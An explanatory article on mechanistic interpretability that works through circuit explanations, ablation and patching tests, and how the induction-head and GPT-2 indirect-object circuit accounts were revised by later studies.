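# Provisional circuit explanations in interpretability: when to accept, revise or discard them

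## What circuit explanations claim and why they are provisional

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by studying the parts inside it. Developers design the training process, but training sets the numbers inside the network, and nobody writes down the resulting procedure, so researchers have to reconstruct it. Many of their reconstructions are circuit explanations, which pick out a small set of parts, assign a job to each, and claim that together they produce one behaviour, such as closing an open bracket or completing a sentence with the right name. Most of these explanations are provisional. Researchers use them without having shown them to be true, and later experiments have narrowed some and contradicted others.

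### Neurons, heads, features and circuits

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result on. Within a layer, a neuron multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the total, commonly replacing it with zero if it is negative. The weights are fixed after training, but the neuron's output, called its activation, depends on the input.

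Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token. Attention heads move information from one token's list to another's, and blocks of neurons then transform each list separately. At the end, the model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token. As Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the list at any layer equals the original list plus everything that heads and neuron blocks have added so far, so researchers can talk about one component's contribution and try removing it.

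A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that researchers think a network represents internally. It may correspond to a single neuron or to a direction, which is a weighted combination of several neurons' activations. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out one behaviour, and a circuit explanation adds a claim about what each of those components computes. Definitions differ on whether the subset must be minimal. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) reserves "circuit" for the smallest set of parts responsible for a task, while Barez and colleagues apply it to any set that jointly contributes to one.

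### A toy circuit of three components

To see how the standard tests work, suppose a small language model has learned to close brackets, and an experimenter scores it by how much more strongly it predicts a closing bracket than other tokens. The score is 10 on text with an open bracket and 0 on text without one.

Two attention heads, A and B, each output 1 when a bracket is open and 0 otherwise. A neuron, C, takes the larger of the two values and adds 9 points to the score if either head outputs 1. Scattered small effects elsewhere in the network add the remaining point when a bracket is open. The score is therefore 9 × max(A, B) + r, where r is 1 when a bracket is open and 0 otherwise. A real experimenter would have to infer this formula from interventions.

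Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or an average to see what changes. Activation patching copies a component's activation from one run of the model into another. In the table, ablation sets the component to zero, and each patched value comes from the run with an open bracket.

| Text and intervention | A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open bracket, no intervention | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
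| No bracket, no intervention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open bracket, ablate A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Open bracket, ablate B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Open bracket, ablate A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Open bracket, ablate C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No bracket, patch in A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| No bracket, patch in B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| No bracket, patch in C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Ablating one component at a time finds only C, because either head is enough without the other. Patching finds all three, but it doesn't always find more than ablation. The guide *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes the opposite case, in which C needs both A and B. Disabling either head then breaks the behaviour, while patching only one head into the other run does nothing because the second head is still off.

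The result also depends on the replacement value. Projects use zeros, averages over a dataset, or values from another input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes these options and reports the objection that zeros and averages both push a model into states far from any it would actually reach. In the toy model, if half the texts in the dataset have an open bracket, the average output of each head is 0.5. Ablating A and B to their averages then leaves a score of 5.5, compared with 1 when they were ablated to zero.

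*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposes three criteria for judging a whole circuit. F denotes the average score, M the full model, and S the proposed circuit, run with everything outside it ablated.

- Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. The measure is the gap |F(M) − F(S)|, and a small gap is good. The pair {A, C} scores 9 on its own, so its gap is 1.
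- Completeness is whether the circuit includes every component that contributes. The experimenter removes the same set K of the circuit's components from both the circuit and the full model, for every possible K, and checks that the two scores stay close. Remove A, and the pair {A, C} falls to 0 while the full model still scores 10 through B. The pair is incomplete. For {A, B, C} the gap never exceeds 1.
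- Minimality is whether every component in the circuit is needed. Removing A from {A, B, C} changes nothing at first, but once B is gone, removing A takes the score from 9 to 0. So A earns its place. A fourth component whose removal never changed the score, whatever else was missing, would not.

In this example, completeness rules out circuits that score well on other reasonable tests. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score, the fraction of performance lost when the circuit is ablated, and a sufficiency score, the fraction that remains when only the circuit is active. {A, C} and {B, C} each score 0.9 on both. They are rival explanations, meaning different accounts of the same behaviour that fit the evidence gathered so far. Identifiability is whether the evidence and the stated criteria single out one explanation, and necessity and sufficiency alone do not do so here. Adding completeness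 leaves only {A, B, C}, but the number of subsets to check grows quickly, from eight for three components to over a billion for thirty, so Wang and colleagues checked a sample.

### Four claims and the evidence for each

"Heads A and B detect an open bracket, and neuron C responds to either by promoting a closing one" makes several claims that are easy to mistake for one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separate these claims using cases from neuroscience, where the same confusions arose earlier.

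The weakest claim is that a part matters to the behaviour, and showing this takes an intervention. Finding information in the part is not enough. Researchers often look for information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. A probe could succeed on a neuron that activates on every open bracket even if nothing later in the network uses that neuron, in which case ablating it would leave the score at 10. Hu and colleagues point to language models that encode linguistic properties their training task never required.

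A stronger claim is that the part computes something specific. Ablating C cuts the score from 10 to 1, but the result would be the same if C responded to any unfinished pair of marks, including quotation marks, rather than only to open brackets. Distinguishing these accounts requires text with an open quotation mark and no bracket. An intervention can also mislead about function by disturbing circuits downstream. When experimenters suddenly silence a certain brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing breaks down at once, yet after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The breakdown after sudden silencing reflected the downstream disturbance as well as the loss of the region's own contribution.

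We can know what each part of a circuit does without knowing how the parts work together. C might need both A and B, or either one might be enough, and the descriptions "detects a bracket" and "promotes a closing bracket" fit both cases. Hu and colleagues describe how neuroscientists settled a similar question in mice, whose two brain hemispheres both hold activity that prepares a movement. The activity recovered quickly after experimenters briefly silenced one hemisphere, but after they silenced both, it had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. Together, the two experiments showed that either hemisphere could hold the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing only one would not have shown. Showing that certain parts of a circuit together produce a behaviour likewise requires intervening on combinations of parts.

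Finally, an explanation has a scope, which is the set of inputs, models and behaviours for which it is claimed to hold. Every number in the toy table comes from one kind of text in one model, so the table doesn't show what happens with brackets nested ten deep, or in a second model trained from a different random starting point. Scope may also differ between parts of an explanation. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the overall algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size although the components that carried it out changed. For such a behaviour, the claim that something takes the larger of two signals would still hold in the next model, even though the claim that C does this would fail.

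Hu and colleagues do not present these as steps that a study must take in order. A result about organisation may lead a researcher to doubt whether single heads and neurons were the right units.

### *Zoom In* and the comparison with early biology

Researchers at OpenAI developed the practice of explaining networks by circuits. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports on several years of studying InceptionV1, an image classifier, and proposes three claims about neural networks in general. The first is that features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions. The second is that features connected by weights form circuits, which researchers can study rigorously. The third, called universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

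Olah and colleagues labelled all three of their claims speculative. They modelled them on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept that cells are the units of living things and that each cell is both an entity in its own right and a building block. Schwann's third claim, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues concluded that a strong, clear statement is worth making even if it may turn out to be as wrong as that one.

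Olah and colleagues had the best evidence for their claims about individual features, especially a family of neurons that they took to detect curves. They gave seven arguments for this interpretation. Images optimised to excite these neurons contained curves, as did the photographs that excited them most. The neurons also responded to artificial curves at the expected angles. When the researchers rotated an image, one neuron stopped responding as the next in the family started. The neurons' incoming weights appeared to implement curve detection, later neurons used their output to detect circles and spirals, and a replacement with weights set by hand behaved much like the original. Olah and colleagues still acknowledged that some other, rare stimulus might excite the neurons. They also reported neurons that fit no single description, including one that fired for both cats and cars. They described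 their evidence for universality as anecdotal, since it consisted of a few simple features that recurred in a handful of image models. They thought circuit research could continue even if universality were false, though it might have to focus on a few important models.

*Zoom In* also proposed a standard for judging such work. Olah and colleagues thought interpretability resembled what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described as a field that does not yet have a paradigm, with no agreement on what to study or how to evaluate results. Some researchers wanted benchmarks and others wanted user studies, both of which tend to measure whether a method is useful. Olah and colleagues wanted a natural science of networks, whose claims could be true or false. They argued that claims about an entire network are hard to make both precise and true, so they proposed starting with small circuits. Anyone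 who understands a small circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights, and if the circuit is small enough, the prediction becomes a matter of mathematics.

In the toy model, if the explanation is right, halving the weight from A to C should leave the score at 10 when B is working and reduce it to 5.5 when B is ablated. Any other result would count against the explanation. These predictions depend on the exact rule for C. The label "bracket neuron" implies neither number, so an explanation that stops at labels lacks the advantage that *Zoom In* claims for circuits. *Zoom In* also acknowledges a limitation, that statements about small circuits cover much less than statements about a model's behaviour. Olah and colleagues expected that with enough effort researchers could break the large statements down into small ones, though in 2020 this was only a hope.

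### Why explanations stay provisional

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) treats any initial description of what a component does as a hypothesis until someone has validated it, and criticizes the field for commonly mistaking hypotheses for conclusions. A provisional explanation is one that researchers use although nobody has shown it to be true. Explanations often remain provisional even after careful work.

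Circuit explanations are provisional partly because they are based on a small range of inputs. An experimenter usually defines a behaviour by collecting examples of it, so the resulting circuit is a circuit for those examples. Barez and colleagues add that studies often report hand-picked examples and leave out failures, which makes it hard for readers to judge how widely a circuit applies. They estimate that even on the chosen examples, a circuit typically explains only 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour.

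Labels are another weak point because people choose them, often after looking at the inputs that activate a component most. Sharkey and colleagues note that arbitrary directions often yield plausible labels. They also describe a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and others on BERT, an early language model, in which annotators gave the same directions dramatically different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence by itself. Experimenters can estimate how weak with a null baseline, which means applying the method where there is nothing learned to find, such as in a network with random weights, and seeing how good the results look.

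Some components compensate for damage. Wang and colleagues found attention heads in the language model GPT-2 small that performed a function only after ablation had removed the heads that normally performed it. In such a network, ablation measures the combined effect of losing a part and the rest of the network's response to that loss. Suppose head B in the toy model stayed at 0 whenever A was working and came on only when A failed. Every ablation score in the table would stay the same. Patching would reveal the difference, because B would be off in the open-bracket run and copying its value across would restore nothing. An experimenter who used only ablation would conclude that B contributes as much as A to a computation to which it normally contributes nothing.

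Researchers can reduce these doubts by combining tests with different weaknesses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, counts the evidence for a circuit as strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it and the effect carries over to new examples. In the toy model, even a correct circuit would fail the ablation test if the experimenter ablated its components one at a time, because removing A alone leaves the behaviour intact.

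People have to decide how to treat explanations that have passed some tests and not others. They can take at least three attitudes toward an explanation: believing that it is true, using it for a stated purpose such as editing a model or predicting its errors, or pursuing it because they find it worth further experiments. Philosophers of science have argued about what each attitude requires. A researcher who has so far ablated only single components of the toy model might pursue the idea that C finds brackets by itself, without believing it or relying on it for anything.

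## Induction heads: an explanation revised after a strict test

An induction head is an attention head that helps a language model continue a pattern from earlier in its text. If a full name appears early in a story and the first name appears again, an induction head raises the score of the surname. Elhage and others described these heads in 2021, in a transformer with two layers of attention heads and no blocks of neurons. In 2022 one group proposed that such heads produce most of what large models learn from their prompts. Another group tested the original two-layer account and found that it explained only about a third of what the heads contribute.

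### Completing a repeated sequence

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value for each token. To determine which tokens it reads from, the head compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far and gives most weight to the best matches. It then copies information from those tokens by adding their values to the current token's list of numbers.

Take the text "Nora Quill laughed. Nora", with each word as one token. The model can predict "Quill" in three steps.

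1. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token to the one after it. The list for "Quill" now records that "Nora" came before it.
2. In the second layer, the induction head forms a query from the latest "Nora". The key for "Quill" carries the information about its predecessor, so the two match.
3. The head copies the value of "Quill" to the latest "Nora", which raises the logit for "Quill".

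A one-layer model cannot do this. A head's attention to "Quill" depends only on the lists for "Quill" and the current token, and without an earlier head the list for "Quill" contains nothing about "Nora".

The rule works whatever the two tokens are. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore defined induction heads by a test on random tokens, where knowledge of English doesn't help. The experimenter repeats a random sequence. To count as an induction head, a head must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token, and it must raise the logit of the token it attends to.

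This definition covers only behaviour, so a head could pass the test using a different mechanism. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of one in which an earlier head finds the first "Nora" and passes its position to the latest one, and the induction head moves that position forward by one to reach "Quill". Researchers could read the three-step mechanism from the weights of small attention-only models, but not yet from those of models that also contain blocks of neurons.

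### The larger claim about in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use its prompt without any change to its weights. Researchers measure it in two ways. In few-shot learning, the prompt gives some examples of a task, such as "France: Paris, Peru: Lima, Kenya:", and the experimenter counts correct answers. The other measure uses loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Loss usually falls as a text goes on, because the model has more earlier text to use. Olsson and colleagues measured how much it falls between the 50th token and the 500th.

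"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large transformers. They would do this partly by matching more loosely, so that an earlier token only has to resemble the current one. The evidence came from 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

Much of it concerned an abrupt change during training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed early, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training text. In the same window, the fall in loss between positions 50 and 500 grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. With a fall of 0.4, the model typically gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability at the later position. One-layer models formed no induction heads and never gained much from longer contexts. The models' new mistakes also fitted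 the explanation. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, models became better at finishing the recurring name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two things can appear together because a third produces both. Olsson and colleagues suggested that models might learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads along with other useful mechanisms. They tested the link by changing the architecture so that each key already contained some of the previous token's key:

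new key for token j = s × (key for token j) + (1 − s) × (key for token j − 1)

Here, s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The change makes a separate previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models with these keys did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than before. A general ability to combine layers cannot explain the one-layer result, because these models have only one layer. But the experiment shows only that induction is enough for a large improvement. Larger models might use other mechanisms as well.

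The strongest evidence came from ablation. In small attention-only models, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. In small models with blocks of neurons, ablation showed that the heads also contribute, but how much was less certain because the neurons might interact with them.

Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, so they relied mainly on a few striking heads and on the timing of the change, which they tracked with only about 15 snapshots of each model across training. In the 13-billion-parameter model, some heads that passed the random-token test also did more abstract matching. When a text was repeated in another language, one head attended to the matching word. Another head was shown lines of text built on a few templates, each followed by a label, and placed about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines with the right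 template. These heads make looser matching plausible, but a few examples are weak evidence of how much in-context learning depends on it.

The paper rates its own evidence as follows.

| Claim about induction heads | Small attention-only models | Small models with neuron blocks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute something | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
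| They contribute the majority | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Other researchers repeated the larger claim while acknowledging that the evidence for it was limited. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes induction heads as "assumed critical" for in-context learning because the two appear together, and it calls for further ablation studies.

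### Causal scrubbing

Ablation can show that induction heads matter, but not that they work by the three steps above. *Causal Scrubbing* describes a test for claims of this kind, which Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, developed in 2022. The researcher first writes the hypothesis as a graph whose nodes are computations and whose arrows show which information each computation uses. If the graph is right, anything left out of it should not matter, and activations that are equivalent under it should be interchangeable. The researcher swaps those activations for ones from other texts and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

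One hypothesis is that neuron C in the toy bracket model depends on head A alone. Ablating only B left the score unchanged, which seems to support it. Causal scrubbing instead replaces B's output with its output on a different text, chosen at random. When the original text has no open bracket and the other text has one, B outputs 1 and the score rises from 0 to 9. If half of all texts have an open bracket, this happens in a quarter of the pairs, and the hypothesis fails.

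*causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports a test on a model with two attention layers of eight heads each. By inspecting attention patterns, the researchers picked out one previous-token head in the first layer and two induction heads in the second. They restricted the test to texts ending in tokens after which induction tends to help. On these texts the model's average loss was 0.160. When only the induction heads received a different text, the loss rose to 0.213. The difference, 0.053, is the contribution to be explained, and the researchers scored each hypothesis by the share of it that survived scrubbing:

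share recovered = (0.213 − loss after scrubbing) / 0.053

In the original account, the induction heads' values come from the tokens themselves, their queries from the current token itself, and their keys from the previous-token head. The researchers imposed these claims one at a time and then all together, and did the same for each revision.

| Hypothesis | Values only | Queries only | Keys only | All together |
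|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original three-step account | 90% | 51% | 79% | 35% |
| Other first-layer heads also contribute, through their average attention to the current or previous token | 97% | 76% | 86% | 62% |
| Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 97% | 87% | 91% | 76% |
| For queries and keys, four first-layer heads run without restriction | 97% | 98% | 97% | 91% |
| Three-token hypothesis, but for queries three of those heads act as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 97% | 91% | 86% |
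| The same, with the previous-token head switching between a typical and an atypical pattern | 97% | 97% | 94% | 89% |

The original account did worst on queries. Each of its claims captured at least half of the effect when tested alone, but when they were tested together the loss was about 0.194, closer to the disrupted model's 0.213 than to the intact model's 0.160. Some of the people who had written the induction heads paper guessed the result roughly right when the researchers described the experiment to them, so they had apparently not considered the three steps a full description.

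The revisions are plausible. Matching two consecutive tokens is better evidence of a repeat than matching one, so it makes sense for the heads to use more than the latest token. The model also contained first-layer heads that attended to every earlier copy of the current token. Those copies are identical at that stage, so reading them gives much the same result as reading the current token again. This equivalence is an explicit part of the 86 per cent hypothesis.

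The 91 per cent hypothesis recovers the most because it exempts four heads from the test and so explains less. A hypothesis that exempted the whole network would recover 100 per cent. The researchers preferred a lower-scoring hypothesis that describes what those heads do. They also acknowledged that this final version is partly wrong, because it sorts the previous-token head's behaviour into only two classes. Within the atypical class, the head attends to different places depending, for example, on whether the last token was "a" or the current one is a full stop.

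Because the researchers adjusted each hypothesis after seeing earlier scores, the 89 per cent figure measures how well the account fits one model on a chosen set of texts. They note that the share falls when the test includes all tokens. These results change the account of how the heads find the match, but do not count against the claim that the heads complete repeated patterns.

### Omitted parts that cancel out

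A hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing and still leave out important components. Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tried the method on artificial graphs whose workings they knew. The method identified true hypotheses and could measure how wrong a false one was, but it failed to reject some false hypotheses because the effects of the swapped parts cancelled out.

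For example, suppose three components respond to an open bracket. Two add 5 points each to a score and the third subtracts 5, so the total is 5 with a bracket and 0 without. To test the hypothesis that only one of the adding components matters, an experimenter replaces the other two components' outputs with their outputs on another text. Those are 5 and −5 if that text has a bracket, and 0 and 0 if it doesn't. They sum to 0 either way, so the total is unchanged and the hypothesis passes perfectly, even though it omits two of the three working parts. Comparing the model's outputs instead of its loss would not reveal the omission, because the outputs are also unchanged.

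Taking the two outputs from separate texts would expose the omission, because one component might then be active without the other. To reduce noise, the induction-head experiments used the same substitute text for every swapped part in a run, so they could have missed a cancelling pair. Errors can also cancel across examples, when scrubbing improves some predictions and worsens others, leaving the average loss unchanged. A vague hypothesis can also pass the test by treating several components as one unit and describing only its inputs and outputs.

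A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. The 35 per cent result is good evidence that the three-step account is incomplete for this model, while the 89 per cent result is weaker evidence that the revised account is complete.

### Function vector heads and few-shot learning

Literal copying cannot complete "France: Paris, Peru: Lima, Kenya:", because "Nairobi" appears nowhere in the prompt. Todd and others proposed a different mechanism in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). A function vector is a list of numbers that represents a task, such as naming a country's capital. Researchers obtain it by averaging the outputs of certain attention heads over many prompts for that task. Adding it to the model's calculation on a prompt without useful examples often makes the model perform the task. In the language model GPT-J, only some of the heads with the largest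 effects also behaved like induction heads on repeated random tokens.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A head's induction score was the attention it gave to the right token in a repeated random sequence. For the function vector score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, patched in the head's average output from correct prompts, and measured how much this restored the right answer.

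The top 2 per cent of heads by induction score were mostly different from the top 2 per cent by function vector score. Seven models had no overlap, and the others had between 5 and 15 per cent. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, the top function vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the top induction heads ranked similarly for function vector score.

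Earlier ablation studies probably overstated the importance of induction heads because of this correlation. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell further than when they removed random heads. But when they left the top function vector heads in place, removing the remaining induction heads did about as little damage as removing random ones in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The gap widened with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model the two kinds of head mattered about equally, which is a problem for strong versions of the universality claim in *Zoom In*.

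The order was reversed on the measure Olsson and colleagues had used, the benefit of a longer context. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced that benefit more than removing function vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. Much of the apparent contradiction between the two papers therefore comes from using "in-context learning" for two abilities. It is harder to explain why, in models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head affected the longer-context benefit no more than removing random heads, when Olsson and colleagues had found large effects in small models. The experiments differed in architecture and in which heads they removed, and either difference might be responsible.

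There are also reasons to be cautious about the few-shot result. Yin and Steinhardt chose function vector heads for their effect on few-shot answers and induction heads for their attention to random text, so a comparison based on few-shot accuracy favours function vector heads. They reduced this problem by scoring heads on 26 tasks and testing ablations on 19 others. Other heads may also have compensated for the ablated induction heads, as backup heads do in GPT-2 small. The ablations show that function vector heads matter, but not how they work out the task from the examples or how later layers use the result.

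### Present standing

The narrower claim, that some attention heads complete repeated sequences, is well supported. Such heads occur in models of many sizes, and in small attention-only models researchers have traced the mechanism in the weights and shown its effect by ablation. The three-step account is a useful first approximation of how these heads work. The more accurate account is more complicated, and the evidence for it comes from a single two-layer model.

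The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning holds for small attention-only models when in-context learning is measured by loss. On the same measure, the claim remains unproven for larger models, where induction heads mattered more than function vector heads but may not account for most of the effect. For few-shot learning in models above a billion parameters, the best evidence is against the claim.

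Induction heads may still be important to few-shot learning during training. In the Pythia models, a family with published training snapshots, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads emerge at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads emerged and kept rising afterwards. Many heads that became function vector heads had high induction scores early in training and lost them later, while no head changed in the opposite direction.

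Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures to explain this. Induction may be a simpler mechanism that some heads use before they develop the function vector mechanism, but this doesn't explain the function vector heads that never had high induction scores. Alternatively, function vector heads may combine induction with something else, and their induction scores may fall as they take on other functions. In that case, though, function vector heads that show little induction should matter less than they do. Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads still develop.

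## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2: how far one explanation reaches

The indirect-object circuit is an explanation of how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, finishes a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The expected next word is "Mary", the indirect object. In 2022 Wang and colleagues traced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" to 26 heads, including induction heads, and proposed that these heads carry out a three-step algorithm. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call it the most studied circuit in any language model. Later studies have mostly confirmed the individual heads' roles, but have also found that the algorithm does not describe the model on slightly different sentences and that the circuit's scores depend on how researchers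 measure them.

### Choosing between two names

Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by the logit difference, the logit of the indirect object ("Mary" in the example) minus the logit of the subject ("John"). Over 100,000 sentences the average was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", and the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. But the right name received only 49 per cent of the probability on average, and most of the rest went to words other than the two names. The logit difference leaves out those words, so an explanation of it covers how the model selects between the two names but not how it comes to predict a name rather than another word.

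The proposed algorithm has three steps.

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

The 26 heads fall into seven classes. "S" stands for the subject.

| Class | Heads | Proposed job |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and record its position |
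| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went", which gives the same information by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the end of the sentence, read from the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from John |
| Name movers | 3 | At the end, attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | At the end, attend to the same name and lower its logit |
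| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over from the name movers when an experimenter ablates them |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by path patching, a narrower form of activation patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Ann and Tom went to the store, Sue gave a drink to". They then copied one head's output from the second run into the first, but only along the direct routes from that head to a chosen destination. They first used the logits as the destination and found the name movers. They then used the name movers' queries, found the S-inhibition heads, and continued backwards.

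They also checked what the heads do. The name movers placed 59 per cent of their attention on the indirect object. In a simulation where a name mover read from a single name, that name was among the head's top five outputs more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. When they patched the routes from the S-inhibition heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John".

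The S-inhibition heads turned out to send two signals, one about which name to avoid and a stronger one about where that name occurred. The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching false positions into those heads' outputs did at least 88 per cent as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, while changing the name but keeping its position did less than 8 per cent as much. So the circuit relies largely on the name's position in the text.

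Wang and colleagues left several parts unexplained. They did not study the blocks of neurons, although the model could not do the task without the blocks after the first layer. They also did not know why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, or how the induction heads supply a position, which is a different job from predicting the next token in a repeated sequence.

### The original scores

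Wang and colleagues ran the circuit alone by replacing everything outside it with average activations from sentences that used the same template and three unrelated names. These averages still contain the information that a name fits at the end, but not which name.

The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so its faithfulness was 87 per cent. A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads and with fewer duplicate-token and induction heads, came within 0.1 of the model. Judged by faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit was therefore better, but it was less complete. When the researchers removed random sets of heads, or whole classes of heads, from each circuit and from the model, the larger circuit still resembled the model and the simpler one did not.

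The larger circuit failed a harder version of the same test. The researchers searched for damaging sets by adding one head at a time, each time choosing the head that most widened the gap between circuit and model. For some sets the gap reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. The two circuits did about equally badly, and the sets mixed heads from several classes in no obvious pattern. In the minimality test, every head changed the score by at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference once the researchers had removed a suitable set of other heads. This rules out heads with no effect, but 1 per cent is a low threshold.

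The explanation also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives her something. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23 per cent of the time. When the added sentence was about John instead, the error rate was only 0.4 per cent, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. They conceded that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

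### Backup heads and copy suppression

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, they were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads had taken over, and the researchers called the eight with the largest effect after the ablation "backup heads". Before the ablation, four of these already behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names, and two favoured the subject. The researchers guessed that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

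The negative name movers were also surprising because they reliably lower the score of the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that they help the model hedge, since training heavily penalizes confident mistakes. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of them, head 7 in layer 10, on ordinary web text instead of sentences about two names. They found that the head has a more general job. In "All's fair in love and", the head works as follows.

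1. Earlier parts of the model predict "love", a word already in the text.
2. The head attends back to "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

In the sentence about the store, the name movers predict "Mary", which appears earlier in the sentence, so the head lowers the logit for that name. Copying happens to be correct here, but the suppression is too weak to change the model's top prediction.

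McDougall and colleagues found this behaviour in the head's weights. For 85 per cent of the tokens in the model's vocabulary, attending to the token made it one of the ten whose logits the head lowered most. For 96 per cent, a prediction of the token matched that same token in the earlier text better than any other. They then stripped the head of everything except copy suppression and measured how much of its effect remained:

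share explained = 1 − (change in predictions with the stripped head) / (change with the head's direct effect ablated)

The change is the average KL divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The result was 76.9 per cent, which is strong evidence because it comes from the kind of text GPT-2 was trained on, not from chosen sentences. But almost a quarter of the effect remains unexplained, and the account does not predict how strongly the head will suppress a word in a given context.

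Copy suppression explains part of the compensation that Wang and colleagues saw. With the name movers ablated, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39 per cent of the compensation by later heads to the two negative heads. The backup heads compensate differently. They normally attend less to a name that the name movers have copied, so ablating the name movers makes them attend to it more and copy it themselves. How they detect the copying is only partly clear. Removing the part of the name movers' output that directly promotes "Mary" changed most backup heads very little, so those heads must depend on other information in the output.

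A weaker form of copy suppression also appears in models trained without dropout, so dropout is unlikely to be the whole reason for compensation. Hedging remains a possible explanation. Removing the direct effect of the head in layer 10 turned GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, but McDougall and colleagues note that this may be a side effect rather than the reason such heads form.

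### How the ablation method changes the score

The 87 per cent figure depends on several choices Wang and colleagues made when they ran the circuit alone. Miller and colleagues varied these choices one at a time while keeping the circuit the same.

- Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections but ablated whole heads. Ablating connections gave substantially higher scores.
- Replacing activations with those from a single other sentence, instead of an average, gave lower scores. The difference was statistically clear only when they ablated whole heads.
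- Ablating at every word, instead of leaving the circuit's heads intact at the words where it uses them, also gave lower scores.
- Scores were higher when the subject's name came first in the sentence, and they rose with the number of sentences in the average.

Under some combinations the score exceeded 100 per cent, and under others it fell below zero. The version closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed ablates connections and respects word positions, and its median score was well over 100 per cent. A score above 100 per cent means that the circuit favours "Mary" more strongly than the whole model does, so the ablation must have removed something that normally weakens the preference.

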